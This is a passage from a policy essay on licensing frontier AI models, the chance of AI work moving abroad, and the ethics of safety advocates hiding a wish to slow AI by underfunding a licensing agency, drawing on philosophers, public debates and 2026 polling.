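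Frequent updates would also make it hard to license individual models. Ball expects that developers may soon update models every week or even continuously. If each update needed a licence, a developer making weekly updates would file 52 applications a year, and a small agency would quickly be overwhelmed. If updates were exempt, a developer could license a modest model and improve it until it was effectively a new one. Ball would prefer regulators to use government-licensed private auditors to examine the company as a whole.

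### Could frontier AI move abroad?

The horse trade moved abroad easily because exporting horses was legal. An American developer could not move a model abroad as easily under the June controls, because it needed a licence to send Fable 5 abroad or even to share it with a foreigner in the United States. A licensing law backed by similar export rules would make it hard for a developer to finish a model at home and release it from another country.

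Customers could switch to foreign models more easily than developers could relocate. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At the end of June, Axios described some of them as rivals to Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, and reported that China was getting closer to a competitor for Mythos. According to Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report on Fable 5 and could show how to exploit one. At least for that task, taking Fable 5 off the market did not deny the ability to anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

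Few customers had a strong reason to switch in June, because Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. They would have more reason if new American models had to wait a long time for licenses. If Chinese open-weight models are six months behind the best American ones, and licensing delays every American release by nine months, the best model the public can use will be Chinese. Licensing can therefore delay public access to a given level of AI only by about as long as Chinese developers take to reach it, unless the government also restricts the use of Chinese models.

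The August framework does not cover open models. Under a licensing law with the same exemption, American developers could avoid the queue by publishing a model for anyone to download. That would make it harder to charge for the model, so the companies with the most expensive models would be the least likely to do it.

Moving the training of frontier models abroad would be much harder, since a developer would need enormous data centres there, filled with advanced chips. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably struggle to take over the largest training projects, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

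Chinese developers may not need to match American spending to benefit from an American delay. Catching up usually takes less computing power than being first, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Ball expects capabilities that need enormous resources today, including those of Mythos, to need far less within 6 to 18 months. Even if a chip shortage keeps China from overtaking the best models inside American companies, it could still overtake the models those companies have on sale.

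Allied countries might also want models that the US government cannot switch off. The sudden loss of Mythos 5 weakened their cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Reddy expects such restrictions to strengthen calls for national control over AI. But most of these countries would have to buy large numbers of advanced American chips to train competitive models of their own, and some would need export licences from the same Commerce Department.

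## Whether advocates should hide a wish to slow AI

An advocate who wanted to underfund an AI licensing agency would have to decide what to tell the legislators who set its budget. That decision matters most for the thin-funding version, which is easier to pass off as an accident. Supporters of slower AI have argued for years about how openly to state their aim, and philosophers have debated for much longer whether a policy can be right if it only works in secret.

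### Slowing AI through demanding rules

In 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "We're going to slow you down" was not a winning political position. He preferred to tell developers what they had to achieve before releasing a product. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a model works internally. Klein thought advocates could win a fight for an interpretability standard, which he said would make the major systems "null and void" because developers did not yet know how to meet it. Senator Chuck Schumer had already put explainability into his outline for AI legislation, although people had told him it might be impossible.

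Klein wanted the explanations as well as the delay. He also wanted money and talented people to go into auditing, because he doubted that auditors understood the models well enough and worried that a weak audit would make an unsafe model look safe. An underfunded agency that still approved some models could produce the weak audits he feared.

Later that year Stephen Clare, a researcher concerned about AI risk, suggested that supporters of an AI pause learn from campaigners who block new housing in England but rarely say they oppose it. The most effective group, in his view, calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and it helped shape a planning system that grants permission sparingly and often with onerous conditions. Clare thought AI campaigners could likewise ask for strict rules instead of a halt. Companies would have to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, or perhaps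 before training it. He also suggested independent audits, ethics reviews and compensation for people whose livelihoods AI disrupted.

Clare's proposal is less devious than his comparison suggests. He thought that people worried about AI wanted safe progress, so campaigners who followed his advice would be asking for what they really wanted. Like Klein, he wanted a demanding test, and an agency without testers could not give one. A company cannot prove that its model is safe unless someone competent checks the proof.

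Some readers doubted that the softer message would work better. One pointed out that successful opponents of earlier technologies, including GM crops and nuclear power, had openly opposed the technology itself. Another argued that AI companies are much more powerful than builders, and that a radical demand can make a moderate one look reasonable. His example was Extinction Rebellion, which called for Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025. He thought the group had helped bring the 2050 target into the mainstream.

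A third reader cited survey estimates that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 percent would oppose it, while 70 percent wanted AI regulated much as the FDA regulates drugs. The pause was less popular than regulation but still had about twice as many supporters as opponents.

The most troubling reply for the underfunding strategy was that rules short of a pause could make people think the danger had been dealt with. A licensing law would look like protection even if the agency had too few testers to provide it, and voters who felt safe might stop asking for anything better.

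### Open opposition, silence and false promises

Suppose an AI agency needs $80 million a year to review models promptly, and an advocate wants Congress to give it $10 million. The advocate could say openly that the smaller budget is meant to delay new models, and nobody would be deceived. The sponsors of the gun rider were similarly frank.

The advocate could also argue only that Congress has better uses for the other $70 million, without mentioning delay. If the advocate believes that, the argument is sincere even though it omits their main motive. Senators know that lobbyists seldom list all their motives, and they can judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

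Silence becomes deceptive when the advocate uses it to create or protect a false belief. Telling the committee that $10 million is enough for prompt reviews would be a lie. If the committee asked an expert witness how many testers the agency needed, and the witness discussed only the cost to taxpayers, the witness would also mislead the senators, because they would be relying on the witness for a complete answer.

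A false promise is worse. An advocate might win votes for the licensing law by assuring senators that reviews will take 60 days, then lobby to keep the agency too small to meet that deadline. Careful wording would not make this honest, because the advocate wants senators to expect 60-day reviews while working to prevent them. Some senators may have supported the law only because of the promise.

Campaigners often ask for less than they want, which can look deceptive but is honest. Someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can ask for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and they do want the $15. An advocate who asks for prompt reviews while planning to prevent them does not want what they are asking for.

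### The case for concealment

People who defend concealment can point to the size of the danger. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 that the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, was between 10 and 90 percent if very advanced AI arrived soon and on roughly its current course. Most people think lying is right in some emergencies, and a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the world would be a larger emergency than any of the usual examples. If a misleading argument about a budget gave safety researchers two more years, the harm to the senators it deceived would seem small.

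People also accept a lot of concealment in politics. A company that wants a weaker rule usually talks about jobs or innovation instead of its profits, and negotiators do not reveal the worst offer they would accept. Advocates who disclosed every motive would be competing with developers who hid some of theirs.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, made the best-known philosophical case for concealment. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes his view that "secrecy may render an action right which would not otherwise be so". A particular lie might do good, but people would lie too often if they came to think lying was generally acceptable. Sidgwick therefore thought utilitarians should keep quiet about some of their conclusions, including this one. Philosophers call such a doctrine esoteric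 morality.

The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", the outlook of colonial rulers who think the truth is for themselves alone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in a 2010 article, *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They discuss a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save four others. They conclude killing the patient would be right in the circumstances they describe, but only if the surgeon could expect perfect secrecy.

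The economist Bryan Caplan quotes that passage in *Singer and the Noble Lie*. Peter Singer once argued that people should give all their surplus wealth to the poor, but in a debate with Caplan he suggested about 10 percent of income. Caplan concluded that Singer almost certainly still held the extreme view and was hiding it to avoid putting people off. Caplan may be wrong, since Singer could have been emphasising a more achievable target. But Singer had defended esoteric morality in print, which gave Caplan a reason to doubt his sincerity. If people learned that AI safety groups approved of hiding their aims, they would have the same reason to doubt everything those groups asked for.

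### How long the plan could stay secret

The surgeon can act alone, but a plan to underfund an agency needs members of Congress, their staff and probably several advocacy groups, who would all have to keep it secret through successive budgets. Suppose ten people know about the plan and each independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it each year. The chance that it stays secret for five years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Even without a leak, opponents might infer the plan, as a WTO panel inferred Europe's freeze on GM crops from public statements and the history of stalled applications.

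The stakes also affect both the benefit of successful concealment and the harm of exposure. Let G be how much concealment would reduce the danger from AI, compared with an open campaign, if the plan stayed secret. Let L be how much concealment would increase the danger if somebody exposed the plan, and p the chance of exposure. Concealment then reduces the expected danger only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. With a 64 percent chance of exposure, G would have to be more than about 1.8 times L. This calculation somewhat understates the case for concealment, because a plan exposed in its fifth year might already have delayed several models.

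L could be large because safety advocates depend on people believing them. Klein said that in a crisis, legislators take ideas from sources they have reason to trust. If a group had misled Congress about an agency's budget, Congress would be less likely to believe its next warning about a dangerous model. Greater danger from AI would increase both the benefit of a successful delay and the harm from losing that trust.

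The deception would also harm other safety groups. If one group had secretly tried to underfund an AI agency, officials might doubt the sincerity of ARI's request for more money for the export-licensing bureau. This is a modern version of Sidgwick's worry about lying, since a tactic that helps one group while it is rare could ruin every group's credibility once it became common.

Brad Hooker defends openness against De Lazari-Radek and Singer in *Publicity in morality*, but notes that they accept strong reasons for transparency in most circumstances. They would therefore have good reason to reject this plan, which would be unlikely to stay secret.

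Esoteric morality also assumes that the people keeping the secret know better than everyone else. The legal philosopher David Luban objected that even if most people are foolish, their leaders may be no wiser. AI safety advocates understand the technology better than most senators, but they disagree about whether a partial slowdown would help. Karnofsky would have liked a worldwide pause but thought a weak, temporary one could be harmful, because development might resume extraordinarily fast when it ended. Underfunding an agency could lead to the same sudden acceleration if Congress abruptly gave it more money.

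### Policies that could survive being announced

Immanuel Kant took nearly the opposite view to Sidgwick. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle the person acts on, is "incompatible with publicity".

The false promise clearly fails Kant's test, because an advocate who announced "I will promise prompt reviews to win your vote, then prevent them" would lose the vote. Openly opposing the budget easily passes. Staying silent about a wish to slow AI can also pass, because the test applies to the principle behind an act, not to every motive the person has. An advocate who sincerely thinks Congress has better uses for the money could announce that principle without defeating the plan.

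However, the result depends on how broadly the advocate states the principle. "Take whatever lawful steps are needed to prevent a catastrophe" sounds acceptable in public, even if one of those steps is misleading a committee. A very specific plan can be just even though announcing it would defeat it. For example, police would ruin a raid on the mafia by announcing the date.

Luban discussed a case very similar to an agency that pretended to test models but really existed to delay them. He imagined courts that existed to keep the peace but let people think their purpose was justice, because people accept rulings more readily if they consider them fair. The plan would fail if the courts announced it, but they might safely announce a more general rule that allowed officials to present one legitimate goal as another.

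He also proposed that if announcing a plan would ruin it, that counts against the plan only if people would have morally good reasons to resist. By that standard, developers' objections to losing money would not show that underfunding was unjust. Senators who had voted for prompt reviews would have a much better reason to object, because the advocate would have tricked them into supporting the law.

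Some advocates might reply that they owe no honesty to companies that endanger everyone. On a similar question in Kant's ethics, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people may sometimes set the moral law aside when they face evil, while Zinkin (2016) finds in Kant a duty to be open about one's maxims even then. But even Korsgaard's view does little to justify the false promise, which would also deceive senators and voters, who may have done nothing reckless.

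John Rawls, the American political philosopher, argued that citizens should justify the use of political power with reasons that all reasonable people can share. For example, a Christian who opposes legal abortion for religious reasons should find a reason that others could accept. Critics worry that this encourages people to give reasons they do not believe. But people of any religion or party can share the wish to avoid a catastrophe, so Rawls's rule gives an advocate no reason to talk about saving public money instead of slowing AI.

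### Fairness to applicants and voters

Under a licensing law, a developer that does the required work is supposed to get a decision from an official. A company might spend months on safety tests expecting that decision. If its opponents have arranged for the agency to fall behind, the company is following rules they never meant to work.

A developer has no right to release a dangerous model, and a government may reasonably forbid everyone to release one until it knows how to test them. The government can announce such a ban openly, and the developer could then stop spending money on an application, argue against the ban, or work on something the law allows. Underfunding the licensing agency instead encourages the developer to keep waiting for a decision that might take years.

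Concealment would also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. A senator could take credit for passing a safety law and then help to underfund the agency. People who wanted new models would blame the agency's director for the delay, and people harmed by a model the agency had reviewed poorly might blame the director too. Voters who approved of the delay would not know which senators to reward.

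Legislators have a stronger duty to be open than private campaigners do, because they exercise power on the public's behalf. A campaigner may have good reasons for privacy, especially if their cause is unpopular. But legislators who write a budget owe voters an explanation of its purpose, so an advocate who needs a senator to help hide that purpose is asking the senator to break a duty.

Public promises can also constrain the people who make them. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that politicians who defend a position with public-spirited reasons find it awkward to abandon those reasons when they become inconvenient. If an advocate had praised prompt, expert reviews to get a licensing law through Congress, others would cite that praise when the agency asked for its budget.

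### The argument over candour

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI safety researcher Katja Grace complained that people worried about extinction from AI hardly considered trying to slow it. She thought they too readily assumed that this would require something like terrorism or an impossible worldwide agreement. She suggested more ordinary methods, such as persuading researchers to stop dangerous work and arguing publicly against it. She had found strangers easy to convince, including Uber drivers and a make-up artist.

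Grace also gave the best argument that a clumsy agency might work. Critics worried that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules. She answered that regulators who only want to slow a broad area of activity do not need to understand it well, because bad regulation usually slows many things down. An underfunded licensing agency could therefore delay models even if its staff could not tell which ones were dangerous. But she wanted people to pursue slower AI straightforwardly, and she warned against clever plans that would be terrible if their assumptions were wrong.

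In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused other safety advocates of lying. They said many of these advocates privately thought that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly backed responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise certain safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They said this silence had hurt their own campaign, because politicians and others told them that most safety experts did not want a halt. They also complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used these policies to portray a moratorium as extreme.

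Several readers thought this went too far. One gave the minimum-wage example and said that backing a second-best policy is honest as long as people do not misstate their real preference. An animal-welfare campaigner doubted that any social movement could succeed without compromise. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the safety teams actually believed that AI progress should stop. If they did not, demanding candour would mean accusing them of dishonesty when they simply disagreed.

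That last objection matters in the case of the researcher Paul Christiano. Leahy and Alfour named him as the "loudest silence", and he published his view the same day. He thought a well-enforced global pause could significantly reduce the risk if the world agreed on that priority. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, which he thought might push development into countries with weaker rules and lead to faster progress later. So he had a substantive reason for not campaigning for an immediate Western pause, whatever he thought about tactics.

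Karnofsky showed that an advocate could be candid and still compromise. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if the decision were his, but that he supported responsible scaling policies because people with very different views could accept them. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. Readers who disagreed with his judgement about what was achievable still knew what he wanted and why they might doubt him. An advocate who wanted a smaller agency could likewise state the wish for delay alongside the budget argument.

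By autumn 2026 it had become much easier to say openly that AI should slow down. On 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety concerns, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). He wrote that developers needed to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Within nine hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had agreed that the pace should be slower (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

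*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day in early December. A few days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was still divided.

These leaders did not ask for the complete halt that Leahy and Alfour wanted. Amodei also called for independent auditors, who would need money and skilled staff. Still, a safety group that asks for slower AI is now repeating what the heads of the largest companies have said in public, so it has much less reason to present the request as something else.

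### The order that "doomers wanted"

People suspected the motives of safety advocates before there was any underfunding plan. Klein described critics who thought that people warning about superintelligent AI were, knowingly or not, part of a "hype system" that sent money to a few companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would serve its own interests. Anthropic's open support for regulation had not protected it from accusations about its motives.

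An episode in May 2026 shows how far the suspicion could spread. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it started. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post, had called the president that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry within the industry that voluntary reviews could become a de facto licensing regime, slow American developers and give China the lead. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and described the order as "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

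The draft was mild, and most of it concerned the government's own computer security. The leaked text quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein made participation in its 90 days of model testing voluntary, although TNW described the testing as mandatory. The text also said that nothing in that section authorised a licensing requirement, but critics still suspected that the draft could lead to licensing.

The episode discourages concealment at least as much as openness. Advocates of concealment might conclude that openness is useless, since opponents will suspect licensing even when a document rules it out. But the drafters had already made the order look harmless, and that did not save it. A secret plan to turn a licensing agency into a bottleneck would have given Sacks proof of what he could otherwise only predict.

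The dispute also shows why advocates would find it hard to stay silent about an agency's capacity. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day review, CAISI might have had to handle all six at once. Before letting a licensing law pass, critics would surely ask how the agency could keep up. Advocates would then have to admit they did not want it to, or give an assurance they did not intend to honour.

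The episode cannot show that suspicion of safety advocates stopped the order. The "doomers" remark came from an unnamed source, and Trump himself said he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed the 30-day version 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, so the critics may have shortened the review period, but they did not permanently block the policy.

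Even some of Trump's allies openly asked for strict rules. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in his movement urged him to require tests of advanced models. They did not get mandatory testing.

### A public that already wants slower AI

Most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, 64 percent said so, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between those two answers.

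Other polls had similar results. In February, before the company leaders called for a slowdown, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. More than half of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid progress, even when the poll mentioned competition with countries like China.

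Support for slowing AI was weaker when Klein advised against asking for a slowdown. In January 2024, a few months after his interview, Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* found that 47 percent favoured slowing AI and 24 percent favoured speeding it up. The later surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure exactly how much opinion changed, but they make his political advice look dated.

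Polls about pace are little evidence of whether people would support an agency that could not do its job. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Many of those who want strict regulation probably imagine officials who test models and reject the dangerous ones, and they might feel cheated by an agency that merely kept everyone waiting.

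Many people also want things that a long delay could put at risk. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Advocates who campaigned openly for a slowdown would have to persuade these people that it was worth some lost innovation, whereas hiding that aim would deny them the chance to decide.

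Public opinion has not yet produced a federal law that slows AI. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and in September one Republican senator blocked an attempt to pass the Warner–Schatz bill without a vote. Advocates would not overcome either obstacle for long by hiding their wish to slow AI. Developers would complain to the White House as soon as their applications stalled, and the president could then ask Congress for more reviewers, even if he did not know that anyone had planned the shortage.
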